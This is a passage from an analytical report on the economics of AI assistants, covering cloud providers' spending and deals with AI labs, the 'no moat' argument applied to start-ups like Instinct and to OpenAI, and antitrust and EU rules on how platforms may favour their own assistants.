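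Amazon has a stake in this forecast because its own models are behind the best, which matters less if customers want a choice of suppliers. If one lab pulled far ahead, it could demand more of the insurer's $100. Amazon's Bedrock also lacks Gemini, which Google sells through its own cloud.

### Fast growth and negative cash flow

AWS's sales grew 39.3% in the third quarter, the fastest rate in nearly five years, to $46.0 billion. Its operating income rose from $11.4 billion a year earlier to $17.8 billion, almost two thirds of Amazon's total, and its operating margin rose from about 35% to about 39%.

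Amazon's free cash flow, the cash its operations bring in minus what it spends on property and equipment, was minus $42.4 billion over the 12 months to September, down from plus $14.8 billion. Its operations brought in $168 billion, but it spent about $211 billion on property and equipment. Amazon expects capital spending of about $220 billion for 2026, up from $128 billion in 2025, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*. Most of that is for AWS, but it also covers robots and satellites. Jassy said the company would spend "meaningfully more" in 2027.

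AWS can report record profits while Amazon runs short of cash because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. Amazon pays the full price of a $50,000 server at the start, but if the server lasts five years, it adds $10,000 a year to costs. Most of the cost of the 2026 equipment will therefore reduce profits in later years, even if nobody wants to rent the servers by then.

Amazon can currently rent out almost all the AI capacity it installs. Jassy said that AWS adds an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers take the capacity nearly as fast. Short-term rentals of the previous generation of Trainium also cost more than in the first half of the year, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese report with a translation of the call. Old chips normally get cheaper, so the higher price is a strong sign of a shortage.

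High profits during a shortage are weak evidence of a lasting advantage, because competitors are still adding supply. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together expect to invest more than $700 billion in capital projects this year (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*). If supply catches up with demand, the price of renting a chip could fall towards the cost of owning one. Jassy told investors that AWS's long-term returns do not depend on scarcity, because customers who keep their data and applications there also buy storage, networking and ordinary computing. He may be right, but investors cannot test his claim while computing power is scarce.

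Amazon also relies heavily on a few customers. AWS has a backlog of $578 billion in signed contracts that it has not yet fulfilled. If the backlog includes all of AIStockWire's $248 billion total for OpenAI and Anthropic, the two labs account for 43% of it. The Decoder's *Anthropic commits 200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* cites an estimate from earlier in the year that the two labs made up about half of the combined backlog at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. The labs' own customers can mostly cut their use at short notice, as Kahn points out, so a fall in demand for Claude would leave Anthropic with less money to pay its cloud bills.

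The contracts give the cloud companies some protection. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon at least $110.0 billion and Microsoft at least $44.9 billion, whether or not it uses the computers (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Spread evenly over the contract terms, that is about $34 billion a year. Anthropic already spent $9.9 billion on all its computing in the third quarter, an annual rate of about $39 billion, so it would probably have to shrink, or move much of its work to other suppliers, before the minimums became a burden. It also had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. But the minimums would be worth little if Anthropic ran out of money, and the cloud companies have to build the capacity before they can charge for it.

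Anthropic can get up to $15 billion more from Amazon as its computing capacity on AWS reaches certain milestones, and it may return some of that money to Amazon by spending it on AWS. But Amazon's investment cannot explain most of the demand, because even the full $33 billion would cover less than a third of Anthropic's $110 billion commitment.

### What the deals between clouds and labs allow

OpenAI depends much less on Microsoft than it used to. OpenAI's *Next Phase of Microsoft Partnership* sets out the terms the companies agreed in April 2026. Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud partner, and OpenAI's products launch first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support what they need. But OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

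Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue, while OpenAI continues to pay Microsoft until 2030. heise online's *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen their billion-dollar partnership* puts OpenAI's rate at 20% of revenue, now with a cap on the total. Under an earlier agreement, these payments could have ended once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined point at which AI matches people across most work. The new terms remove this condition (Directions on Microsoft, 2026).

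In February, Amazon promised to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, some of it in the form of cloud services. The investment was part of a $110 billion funding round that valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money, according to Quartz (2026). At that price, the full $50 billion would buy about 6% of the company.

The table compares these deals with Amazon's and Google's agreements with Anthropic.

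| | Microsoft and OpenAI | Amazon and OpenAI | Amazon and Anthropic | Google and Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake | About 27% in October 2025, probably less now | $15 billion at first, up to $50 billion | About $18 billion invested, up to $15 billion more, cap of 12% | $10 billion in March 2026 on top of earlier investments, up to $20 billion more, cap of 14.99% |
| Exclusive right to sell the models | No | No | No | No |
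| Lab's spending commitment | $250 billion | About $138 billion | At least $110 billion by April 2036 | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Cloud's share of model sales | 20% of OpenAI's revenue, up to a limit | Not public | About half of gross profit on sales through AWS | Not public |
| Use in the cloud owner's products | Licence until 2032 | Custom models | For a fee | Not public |

The $138 billion is what remains of AIStockWire's total for Amazon after subtracting Anthropic's minimum. OpenAI has not published its cancellation terms, so its commitments may be less firm than Anthropic's. Anthropic can cancel only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract, though its contract with Microsoft also lets it cancel any capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver.

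Google's further $20 billion depends partly on Anthropic's revenue, but the revenue targets are blacked out in the published contracts, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Amazon and Google can also waive the caps on their stakes, so the caps do not rule out larger holdings.

A larger stake in Anthropic would not necessarily give Amazon more control. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes Class N shares, which are held mainly by business partners and carry almost no votes. After the public offering, a company owned by Anthropic's founders will have 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Amazon can therefore profit from Anthropic's growth without being able to make Anthropic favour Alexa.

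### When several clouds sell the same model

Anthropic sells Claude through AWS, Azure and Google Cloud as well as directly. If AWS raised its charges or was slow to offer a new version, the insurer could use Claude through another cloud or buy it from Anthropic. AWS might keep storing the insurer's files but could lose the most profitable part of its spending. OpenAI has also been free to sell through several clouds since April, and Amazon had added several GPT-6 models to Bedrock by October. Before then, a business that wanted to buy OpenAI's models from its usual cloud supplier had a good reason to choose Azure.

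Labs can also influence how a cloud company sells their models. The Information reported that Anthropic was frustrated by how slowly Bedrock's engineers added its new features. An agreement from April lets AWS customers use Anthropic's own platform with their existing account and bill. The insurer would still pay through Amazon, but its developers would use and get to know Anthropic's platform rather than Bedrock.

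For Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability on Bedrock, Anthropic now requires 30 days of data retention so it can look for misuse, and the data leaves AWS's security boundary. The forum thread *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos and future models* quotes the announcement. The requirement removes one of Bedrock's selling points for Anthropic's strongest models, since Jassy tells customers that AWS never shares what they type with the maker of the model.

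The cloud companies still have an advantage over the labs because many large businesses have already approved them as suppliers. A large insurer may take months to approve a new supplier, but one that uses AWS has already signed a contract, checked AWS's security and stored its data there. This probably explains why nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces even though the cloud companies take a large cut. AWS has this advantage only with businesses that already use it, and Azure and Google Cloud have the same advantage with their own customers.

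### Does a cloud help its owner's own assistant?

A cloud company can profit from an assistant's success without owning the assistant. If ChatGPT wins, Microsoft gets a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, and Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon all earn money by renting it computing power. If Claude wins, Amazon and Google gain as suppliers, resellers and shareholders. The Information attributed much of Google Cloud's 63% growth in early 2026 to Anthropic's API, although Claude competes with Google's Gemini. Cloud companies can also sell computing power to small companies such as Instinct.

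How much a cloud company earns depends partly on which assistants win. Gemini and Grok run mainly in their owners' data centres, so Amazon would earn little if either replaced Claude and ChatGPT. All this income would also be worth less if competition among the cloud companies lowered rents.

There is much less evidence that owning a cloud makes the owner's assistant win. Microsoft has a large cloud and a licence to OpenAI's models, but Copilot is still far behind ChatGPT. Amazon's coding assistant Kiro, its workplace assistant Quick and Alexa for Shopping all rely on Claude, according to The Next Web (2026). The Information reported that AWS executives worry people will see such products as just wrappers around Anthropic's technology.

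Being a major investor and supplier did not protect Amazon from a change in pricing either. It used to pay Anthropic by the computing hour and will pay by the token from 2027. If Amazon's engineers doubled a server's output from 10 million to 20 million tokens an hour, Amazon's cost per token would halve under the old terms but stay the same under the new ones. Amazon denies that the change will raise its costs, but it is considering using OpenAI's models and its own for some of the work.

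Google can make the strongest case that owning a cloud helps an assistant, because it designs its own chips, trains Gemini on them and does not have to pay another company's profit margin. But Google also distributes Gemini through Android, Chrome and Google Search, so we can't determine from Gemini's growth how much the data centres contributed.

When Google uses its own chips to run Gemini, it gives up the rent Anthropic would pay for them, which is high in a shortage. But owning the chips guarantees Google a supply that a start-up might not be able to get at any price. Google has to decide how many chips to use for Gemini's non-paying users and how many to rent to Anthropic for Claude.

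## The argument that assistants on other companies' phones and models have no moat

Instinct, the start-up whose assistant works by text message and phone call, owns no phone system, shop or cloud, and seems to rely largely on other companies' models. Sceptics say such a company has "no moat". The investor Warren Buffett popularised the metaphor of a moat around a business, and the phrase "no moat" spread through the AI industry in May 2023, after someone leaked an internal Google memo.

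### The Google memo

Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo's text in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Fortune (2023) identified its author as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer who had shared it within Google a month earlier. The memo is about models rather than assistants. Sernau argued that models anyone could download would soon overtake Google's and OpenAI's.

Meta had released a language model called LLaMA to researchers in February, and its parameters leaked about a week later. Hobbyists quickly improved it, many of them using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the model's parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to add to them. Suppose one of the model's tables has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA builds the correction by multiplying a 4,096 by 8 table with an 8 by 4,096 table. Together, these two tables contain 65,536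 numbers to train, 1/256 as many as the full table.

Sernau estimated that such a correction cost about $100. People could also stack these corrections, so the hobbyists' improvements accumulated, while a company that trained a new giant model from scratch discarded its earlier refinements. Sernau advised Google to take small models more seriously and publish some of them, and doubted that anyone would pay for a restricted model when a free one was about as good.

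The evidence that the free models were "about as good" was thin. One of them, Vicuna, had come close to Google's chatbot in a test scored by OpenAI's GPT-4, a method Sernau admitted was suspect. Human raters preferred another, Koala, to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time. Later that May, researchers at Berkeley, including some who had built Koala, found that such models had picked up ChatGPT's style far better than its knowledge, and that raters often didn't notice the difference.

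Sernau was right that free models would stay close. In December 2026 the best free model was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. But people still pay for closed models. OpenAI has more than 50 million subscribers, and Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Small models also did not make giant ones unnecessary. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2, released in 2025, had about a trillion parameters. In the memo, Sernau called Meta the "one clear winner," but Meta no longer makes the best open-weight model even among American companies.

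### How the phrase reached assistants

People soon began to use the phrase for products that put an interface on somebody else's model, which they called "wrappers". Start-ups that let users ask questions about a PDF file were an early target, because OpenAI added the same feature to ChatGPT in October 2023. Against today's assistants, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Rivals can rent the same models.
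2. Rivals can quickly copy the assistant's features.
3. The owner of the phone, shop or model can block the assistant or imitate it.
4. Users can leave cheaply.
5. So no profit above the competitive level lasts.

### Renting the same model

Two companies that pay to use Claude can still build very different assistants, because each writes its own instructions, picks its own tools and decides when the assistant has to check with the user. An established company also has experience that a newcomer doesn't get with access to the model. A company whose assistant has cancelled 50,000 gym memberships knows which gyms require a letter and which hide the cancellation button, and it can add that knowledge to the assistant's instructions or train a small model on it.

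But the company with the most users gains experience fastest. Instinct passed 100,000 users within weeks of its launch, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Instinct's $10 Billion Bet* (2026), while more than 10 million people set up Meta's Muse in about six weeks. Meta should therefore learn faster, unless Instinct's users set much harder tasks.

Datawhale's *一款免费的AI产品，靠什么支撑百亿美元估值？* (2026) describes a couple who appeared on the big screen at the US Open tennis and wanted the footage. They sent their seat numbers to the assistant Instinct, which emailed the tournament, looked for recordings, asked customer service and, after 18 hours, got the clip from the editing staff. The experience gained from such a task is hard to reuse, though, because few people will ever ask for the same thing.

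### Copying the features

A company that can copy a feature may choose not to because it would lose revenue. Instinct finds forgotten subscriptions and cancels them. Apple takes a commission on many of the subscriptions people buy through its App Store, so it would lose income whenever Siri cancelled one of these. Amazon would lose advertising revenue if its assistant ignored sponsored products. A company with no such income to protect can offer assistant features that the large platforms would be slow to match.

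Noah Shinn, Instinct's founder, makes a version of this argument. Shinn rejects advertising because an agent may become more persuasive than its user and could talk people into things they don't need. Instinct is free for users and plans to take a commission from merchants, as Apple Pay and American Express do.

This protects Instinct from Amazon better than from Meta, which also plans to make its money from a cut of transactions. Commissions also create a conflict of interest. Shinn estimates that luxury hotels would pay 20% to 30% for a booking. Suppose Instinct earns 25% on a $600 room and 10% on a $300 room that would suit the traveller just as well. It would make $150 from the first and $30 from the second. Shinn may well have Instinct recommend the cheaper room, but the traveller would find that hard to check.

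### Blocking and imitation by the owners

*Instinct invite* (Neely, 2026) describes using the assistant through iMessage, WhatsApp and email. Apple owns iMessage, Meta owns WhatsApp, and both companies have their own assistants. Both have also shut out other companies' products. In December 2023 Apple repeatedly blocked Beeper Mini, an app that let people use iMessage on Android phones, and in January 2026 new terms from Meta forced ChatGPT off WhatsApp.

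Instinct could fall back on ordinary text messages, phone calls and email, which no single company controls. Its users would lose some conveniences. For example, Dotson reports that Instinct uses iMessage location sharing to detect when someone arrives somewhere and make suggestions.

A shop that blocks agents, as Amazon blocks Muse, is harder to work around. Instinct can sometimes phone a business whose website blocks it. However, *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants* (Constantin, 2026) points out that since August 2 EU law has required such systems to say at the start of a call that they are an AI, which gives a busy restaurant a chance to hang up.

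Imitation looks like the bigger danger. As Constantin notes, Muse books, buys and negotiates in much the same way as Instinct, and Reuters found that Meta was testing the use of human contractors to make Muse's phone calls. Muse came out only weeks after Instinct attracted attention, too soon for Meta to have built it in response. Both companies had probably drawn the same conclusion from OpenClaw. That is hardly better for Instinct, because it means the basic idea was available to everyone from the start.

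### Whether users can leave cheaply

Suppose that switching assistants would take someone an evening, which she values at $60, and that she expects to use an assistant for three more years. Her current assistant could then cost up to $20 a year more than an equally good competitor before she has a reason to switch.

Competitors can do the same calculation, and each can justify spending up to $60 to win her before she settles on an assistant, for example by giving her the first year free. If they all do this, they spend as much to attract users as they later earn from keeping them. Switching costs can therefore make existing users profitable without making the company profitable overall. Instinct's free early access, Muse's free service and the cost of providing both fit this pattern quite well.

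Huxiu's *对话Instinct创始人* (2026), a translation of Shinn's interview on the podcast *Invest Like the Best*, presents trust as Instinct's moat. Shinn says people take two or three weeks to let the assistant use a bank card or mailbox. Adding the card to a second assistant takes a minute, so the delay comes from people needing time to feel comfortable. Nobody seems to know whether people who have learned to trust one assistant need as long to trust the next.

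Instinct may have a better defence in the connections between its users. Two people's Instincts can find a meeting time without either person writing an email. One group of six friends has theirs plan a weekly outing by comparing calendars, interests and recent Spotify listening. Anyone in the group who moved to Muse would lose this shared planning. This is a *network effect*, meaning that a product becomes more useful to each person as more of the people around them use it.

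Because users join when friends invite them, such groups can form while Instinct is still tiny. But a group of six can also easily agree to move to Muse together. Meta already knows who most people's friends are, and it could offer the same feature to far more people.

### How easily new competitors can start

All four premises could hold and profits could still last if few companies could afford to compete. But Instinct reached its $10 billion valuation with 14 employees, by Datawhale's count, which suggests that other small teams could do something similar. Dotson counts about a dozen prominent agent products and names Wajo, Ollie and Poke as Instinct's closest start-up rivals.

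However, running an agent all day is becoming more expensive than building one. If a new assistant needs a billion dollars' worth of computing power to serve the public, most teams of 14 will never be able to release one. That cost would protect Instinct from the next start-up, but not from Meta.

### Instinct's figures

Most of what anyone outside knows about Instinct's performance comes from Shinn.

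| Measure | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation, September 28 | $10 billion, up from $2.5 billion a month earlier | Price that investors paid |
| Money raised in total | $1.35 billion | Funding rounds |
| Users | More than 100,000 within weeks | Press reports |
| Growth at its fastest | 10% to 11% a day | Company |
| Purchases made through Instinct | About $1 billion a year at the current rate, half of it travel | Company |
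| Users who link a credit card after about three weeks | About 40% | Company |
| Users who stay after linking a sensitive account | About 80% | Company |
| Revenue | Not disclosed | – |

Growth of 10% a day doubles the number of users roughly every week. At that rate, 100,000 users would become about 30 million in two months, so it can't have lasted long. Instinct also lacked the computers to support it, a shortage that The Information's *Personal AI App Instinct Faces Compute Crunch* reported in September. Shinn says new computing clusters take months to arrive, so the company has to guess its needs far in advance. If it orders twice what it uses today, the new machines could be full within a week, but if it orders ten times as much and growth slows, it pays for idle ones. The invitation system therefore limits demand as well as creating excitement.

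The 80% retention figure applies to users who had linked at least one sensitive account and also found the product valuable. People who give an assistant their credit card are mostly those who already like it, so the figure is weak evidence that linking the card makes them stay. Shinn doesn't say what happens to the rest. The retention period is also unclear, but it can't have been more than a few months because the product was so new.

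Shinn says using frontier models through their APIs would cost too much for a free service that runs all day. In August the journalist Alex Heath wrote that Instinct "seems to be orchestrating off-the-shelf models" with some fine-tuning. Shinn has since described a system that answers users with fast models and processes background work later in batches. Instinct also uses distillation. It probably still starts from other companies' models, but it may run many of them itself.

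Shinn expects more than 90% of an agent's tokens to go on background work. If Instinct could process that 90% at a tenth of the usual price, its total bill would fall by 81%. But Shinn also expects agents to need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as chatbots, so even after that cut, an agent would cost roughly 20 to 200 times as much to run as a chatbot. Meta and the labs also use batching and distillation, which are standard methods.

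The claimed $1 billion of purchases would bring in $25 million to $30 million a year at the rate Shinn says Shopify earns from its merchants, and about $100 million at Amazon's rate. The valuation is 100 to 400 times these amounts. The early users also seem to be unusually well off. $1 billion across 200,000 users is $5,000 each, which is believable for Silicon Valley professionals who travel a lot. People who join later will probably spend less, but checking their email will cost just as much.

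### Cursor and the Humane pin

The programming tool Cursor is an older test of the argument. It was a leading way to write code with AI and, as Siegler notes, ran largely on Anthropic's models. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI released their own programming agents, Claude Code and Codex. Both labs could now sell to programmers directly, while Cursor had to buy its models from them.

Cursor kept growing regardless. In November 2025 it said its annualized revenue had passed $1 billion. By then it had released its own model, Composer, and in April 2026 it began training models with SpaceXAI. In June, SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor's maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion in stock (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). When the sale closed on August 14, Cursor (2026) said SpaceX's computers would let it build models that were stronger and "more economical to run".

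Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, and proposed November 12 as the last day. The notice period of about 11 weeks was the longest that its contract with Cursor provided for. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the lab did not trust SpaceX to follow OpenAI's terms of service, because other Elon Musk companies had broken contracts. That reason may be sincere, but the decision also hurts a competitor of Codex.

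The first three premises were true of Cursor. Rivals used the same models, the labs offered similar features, and one supplier decided to leave. Cursor's owners still received SpaceX shares worth $60 billion. The price doesn't disprove the conclusion, because Cursor had not published its profits and SpaceX paid with its own shares days after a record stock-market debut. The sale is also consistent with the no-moat argument, since a founder who believed it would sell to a company with its own models and computers.

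Humane tried to do without the phone. It began selling its AI Pin in April 2024 for $699 plus $24 a month. The pin clipped to the user's clothes, answered questions using OpenAI's models, and projected text onto their palm. Reviewers found it slow, unreliable and prone to overheating. The Verge reported that for part of that summer customers returned more pins than they bought. In February 2025 HP bought most of Humane's assets for $116 million, about half of what investors had put in, and the pins stopped working at the end of the month.

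Humane's pin failed because it was a poor product. Nobody had to copy or block it, so its failure does not show that assistants have no moat. Most start-ups fail for reasons like this, so even a long list of failed assistants would not show that competition had taken away their profits.

### The same argument against OpenAI

Premise 4 applies to the labs too. In *How will OpenAI compete?*, published in February 2026, the technology analyst Benedict Evans makes the case against the largest of them. He writes that about half a dozen organisations have roughly equal models and overtake one another every few weeks, and that nothing in the business makes a leader's advantage grow by itself. Windows had an advantage that did grow, because its users attracted developers, whose software attracted more users. But when a developer builds a product on GPT, the product's users don't know or care which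 model it runs on.

Evans accepts that OpenAI has far more users than its competitors but considers them loosely attached. Only 5% paid, and 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. Evans calls the ChatGPT app itself a "thin wrapper", with a box for typing and a box for the answer. Web browsers were as hard to tell apart as chatbots are, and Microsoft used its control of Windows to take the browser market from Netscape. Evans thinks Google and Meta could take OpenAI's market in the same way.

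The message count probably understates people's attachment, because ChatGPT's audience roughly doubled during 2025, so many users had only part of the year to send messages. If 5% of 900 million users pay, that is still 45 million customers. In iamskeole's Hacker News thread about *How will OpenAI compete?*, one commenter asked what share of Google's or Meta's users pay. Another replied that those companies can serve a free user for almost nothing and earn money from advertising, while every ChatGPT conversation uses expensive computing.

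Since February, the evidence has only partly supported Evans's argument. ChatGPT's share of American prompts fell sharply in the first half of 2026, so its lead was fragile. But Evans expected brand and distribution to decide the competition, and wrote that Claude had "close to zero consumer awareness". Claude's share grew more than fivefold over the same months without a default position. Users who can easily leave ChatGPT can evidently be drawn away by a better product, not only by one with better distribution.

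Several commenters in the thread thought Evans underestimated the models. One pointed out that an improvement from 85% to 90% on a benchmark removes a third of the errors, which a user may notice more than the five-point gain in score. Another argued that open models keep up partly by distilling closed ones, so the labs could pull ahead by keeping their best models for their own products. Premise 1 would then be false. But a lab that did this alone would lose its API customers to other labs.

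Evans also considers whether the cost of training will leave only a few labs, as the cost of factories did in chipmaking. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, has little influence over the apps that run on them, and Evans suggests that a surviving lab might be in the same position. But TSMC is one of the most profitable manufacturers in the world. A company can have a moat without power over what its customers build, so the essay is more convincing about OpenAI's lack of power than about its future profits.

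### Why renting hurts Apple and Amazon less

Apple and Amazon depend on other companies' models, as Instinct seems to. Samsung can also buy Gemini's technology, so having it gives Apple no lasting lead over Samsung. The table applies the four premises to three companies.

| Premise | Instinct | Apple's Siri AI | OpenAI's ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals can get a model as good | Yes | Yes | Often, within months |
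| Rivals can copy its features | Yes | Not those that need control of the iPhone | Yes |
| Others can block it | Apple, Meta and shops | Shops and app makers | Apple, Google and shops |
| Users can leave cheaply | Yes at first, perhaps less so later | From Siri yes, from the iPhone no | Mostly |

Apple benefits when good models are cheap and plentiful. It pays less for them, and the remaining difference between assistants is access to the user's messages, screen and apps, which nobody can rent. This abundance hurts Instinct, because every new competitor can buy the same models and Instinct has little that they lack.

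Apple also doesn't need to make a profit on Siri. If it makes $400 on each iPhone, Siri AI only has to win or save 2.5 million iPhone sales a year to cover the $1 billion Apple reportedly pays Google annually. That is roughly 1% of the iPhones Apple sells in a year, though Apple also has to pay to run Siri's servers. Amazon can likewise treat Alexa for Shopping as a cost of selling more goods. Competition could push the price of an assistant to zero without doing either company much harm, but a start-up that sells nothing else would have to close or find another source of income.

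This defence weakens if the asset behind it loses value. The iPhone's privileges, for example, would matter less if people came to do most things through an agent in the cloud. Owning a scarce asset also does not make the assistant good. Amazon's shop gives people a reason to ask Alexa about dishwasher tablets but not about a contract.

### Why "no moat" does not mean "no business"

A company without a moat can still earn a normal return, as most restaurants, hauliers and accountants do. An assistant without a moat would not be worth $10 billion, but it could survive by serving a particular group well, such as small landlords or parents of disabled children, and charging enough to cover its computing costs.

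Temporary profits also have value. Suppose a start-up earns $100 million a year above the competitive return for four years, until rivals catch up. At a discount rate of 10%, those profits are worth about $317 million today, almost a third of the $1 billion that a permanent moat with the same annual profits would be worth. However, few assistants have had a head start of even four months.

A founder can also sell the company before its profits disappear or before it makes any. Heath reports that Cognition, which had already bought Windsurf, bought Poke, a text-message assistant much like Instinct. The buyer may want the team, the users or the software even if the start-up could never have defended its market alone.

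Sequoia, Benchmark and Coatue could think the no-moat argument is 95% likely to be right about Instinct and still invest in it. At the same 10% rate, a company worth $10 billion has to earn about $1 billion a year indefinitely, as much as the total value of the purchases Instinct says it now handles. But if Instinct had one chance in 20 of becoming a $200 billion company and were otherwise worthless, $10 billion would be a fair price.

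## Laws that limit how a platform may favour its own assistant

Whether Instinct ever gets near $200 billion depends partly on the law. Apple, Meta and Amazon can each refuse it something it needs, but the advantage this gives them lasts only as long as the refusal is legal. OpenAI cannot get ChatGPT access to an iPhone owner's text messages by improving its models, but a court or parliament could require Apple to allow it. Requiring companies to give access would not take away Amazon's fast delivery or make people prefer Copilot.

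American antitrust law mostly leaves even a very large company free to choose whom it deals with. Courts intervene once someone proves that the company used its power to shut out competition. The European Union has similar law, but since 2024 it has also imposed a list of obligations on the largest platforms, whether or not anyone has proved harm.

### Google's contracts for Gemini

US judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, partly by paying for default positions. His remedies judgment of September 2025 also covers the Gemini app. Mehta wanted to stop Google from using the same kind of contract to extend its dominance in search to assistants, though he did not find that it had a monopoly in AI.

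For six years, Google may not:

- make a licence for its app store depend on a phone maker installing or promoting Gemini;
- make payments for one product, such as Search, depend on the partner also carrying another, such as Gemini;
- make such payments depend on keeping a product in place for more than a year;
- stop a partner from offering a competing assistant, browser or search engine.

This matters a lot to Samsung, which depends on Google's app store. Samsung can now give Perplexity or ChatGPT a prominent place without losing the store or Google's payments for search. It therefore has stronger alternatives when it negotiates over Gemini, and Google may have to pay more for Gemini to open from the side button on Galaxy phones.

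Google can still pay for that button, though. The government asked for a ban on payments for default positions, and Mehta refused, mainly because a ban would have hurt the companies that receive the money, including phone makers and small browser companies such as Mozilla. He also cited AI, writing that investors had put enormous sums into companies like OpenAI, which were better placed to challenge Google than any search company had been for decades, except perhaps Microsoft. Millions of people already asked chatbots things they would once have typed into Google. Mehta admitted he was uneasy about predicting where this would lead, and said he could reconsider a payment ban if competition did not recover.

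His confidence in the newcomers looks about half right so far. ChatGPT is still ahead, but Gemini gained on it quickly in the first half of 2026, when Google was legally allowed to pay for default positions. Nobody has worked out how much of that gain the payments caused.

The judgment stops Google from making Gemini a condition of something else, but Google can still outbid everyone. The one-year limit gives a better assistant a chance to replace Gemini fairly soon, but only if its maker can match Google's payments or the phone maker thinks the assistant will help it sell more phones. The judgment seems to have little bearing on the models behind Siri AI, because Google is selling technology to Apple rather than paying Apple to distribute an app.

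Google appealed the judgment in January 2026 and asked to postpone the parts that make it share search data and results with competitors, but not the limits on its contracts. The Justice Department and most of the states that had sued appealed in February. If the government wins, the courts could reconsider the payments themselves, which would threaten Apple's income from search and Gemini's place on Galaxy phones.

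### xAI's suit against Apple and OpenAI

xAI, now part of SpaceX, sued Apple and OpenAI in a Texas federal court in August 2025. It objected to ChatGPT being the only chatbot built into Siri. According to the complaint, this gave OpenAI a stream of iPhone users' questions that no competitor could get, and OpenAI could use these to improve its models. xAI also accused Apple of favouring ChatGPT over Grok in the App Store's rankings.

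Apple replied that its agreement with OpenAI was not exclusive and that no law required it to add every chatbot at once. In autumn 2025 Judge Mark Pittman refused to dismiss the case in a brief order that left the merits to be decided later.

Later events help each side a little. Siri still offered only ChatGPT in September 2026, two years after the agreement, so the fact that the agreement is not exclusive seems to have made little practical difference. But OpenAI complains that it gained little from being inside Siri, and if that is true, it is hard to argue that being left out did Grok great harm.

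A victory for xAI could end ChatGPT's special place in Siri's menu. It would not let Grok search an iPhone owner's messages or press buttons in other apps, because ChatGPT cannot do those things through Siri either.

### The EU's Digital Markets Act and Android

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to *gatekeepers*, companies that the European Commission has designated because businesses depend on their platforms to reach customers. Apple is a gatekeeper for iOS, and Google is one for Android. Article 6(7) requires *interoperability*, meaning that a gatekeeper must let other companies use the same operating system features as its own products, free of charge.

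The duty requires Google to give rival assistants the same access to the phone that Gemini has. If Gemini can wake up when the phone's owner speaks, for example, ChatGPT must be able to as well. Google doesn't have to give ChatGPT access to parts of the phone that no assistant can use. The Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue for breaking the rules, and up to 20% for repeated breaches, according to the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A*.

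The Brussels think tank Bruegel (2026) describes the Android proceedings as the first use of Article 6(7) for AI services. The European Commission opened them in January 2026, published draft measures in April and adopted a final decision on July 16. Its *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google has to open.

| Feature | What a rival assistant could do with it | May Google require a certificate? |
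|---|---|---|
| Home button | Open when the owner holds the button down | No |
| Wake word | Answer to its own name, even with the screen off | No |
| Data that apps store on the phone | Search many apps in one go | Yes |
| Awareness of context | Show a flight number when the owner's partner asks for it | Yes |
| Live sensor data | Follow what the microphone, camera and screen pick up | No |
| Actions that apps offer | Send a message or schedule a meeting | Yes |
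| Screen automation | Work through a supermarket's app in the background | Yes |
| System settings | Turn off Bluetooth or dim the screen | Yes |
| Google's on-device models | Summarise text without an internet connection | No |
| Its own on-device models | Run with the same share of the phone's hardware as Google's | No |
| Background running | Finish a task while the phone is in a pocket | No |

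The phone's owner must consent, and developers can keep their apps' data and actions away from assistants, but Google must include Gmail, Calendar, Maps and Messages, among others. The decision covers Android phones from all manufacturers, and Google may not reserve the features for the phone's default assistant. That last condition may matter most, because the default assistant currently gets privileges as well as attention. Under the decision, someone could keep Gemini as her default and still have Claude read her screen and order her groceries.

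Most of this has to work in Android 18 by August 1, 2027. Support for several assistants listening for different wake words is not due until a year later.

The decision does not stop phone makers from selling the default position, so Google can keep buying it. Gemini also keeps its quality, its name and its access to Google's cheap computing. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have an Android phone, and most of them will encounter Gemini first. But trying an alternative changed some people's minds in the Bing experiment, and a rival that can do everything Gemini does will be much easier to try seriously.

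#### Google as examiner

The April draft had no certificates, but the final version lets Google check whether a rival meets standards of privacy, security and integrity before opening five of the features to it. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, points out that these five are almost exactly the ones a rival needs most, because they let an assistant see what is going on and act on it.

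Google has to publish draft conditions by February 1, 2027 and final ones by May 1. It then has four weeks to assess each application. The conditions must be objective and the same for everyone, and Google may not add commercial demands. Independent bodies can also issue certificates, but Google approves those bodies, can revoke certificates and appoints whoever hears appeals. Google may also suspend an assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of practices that could seriously harm users, but the decision doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be.

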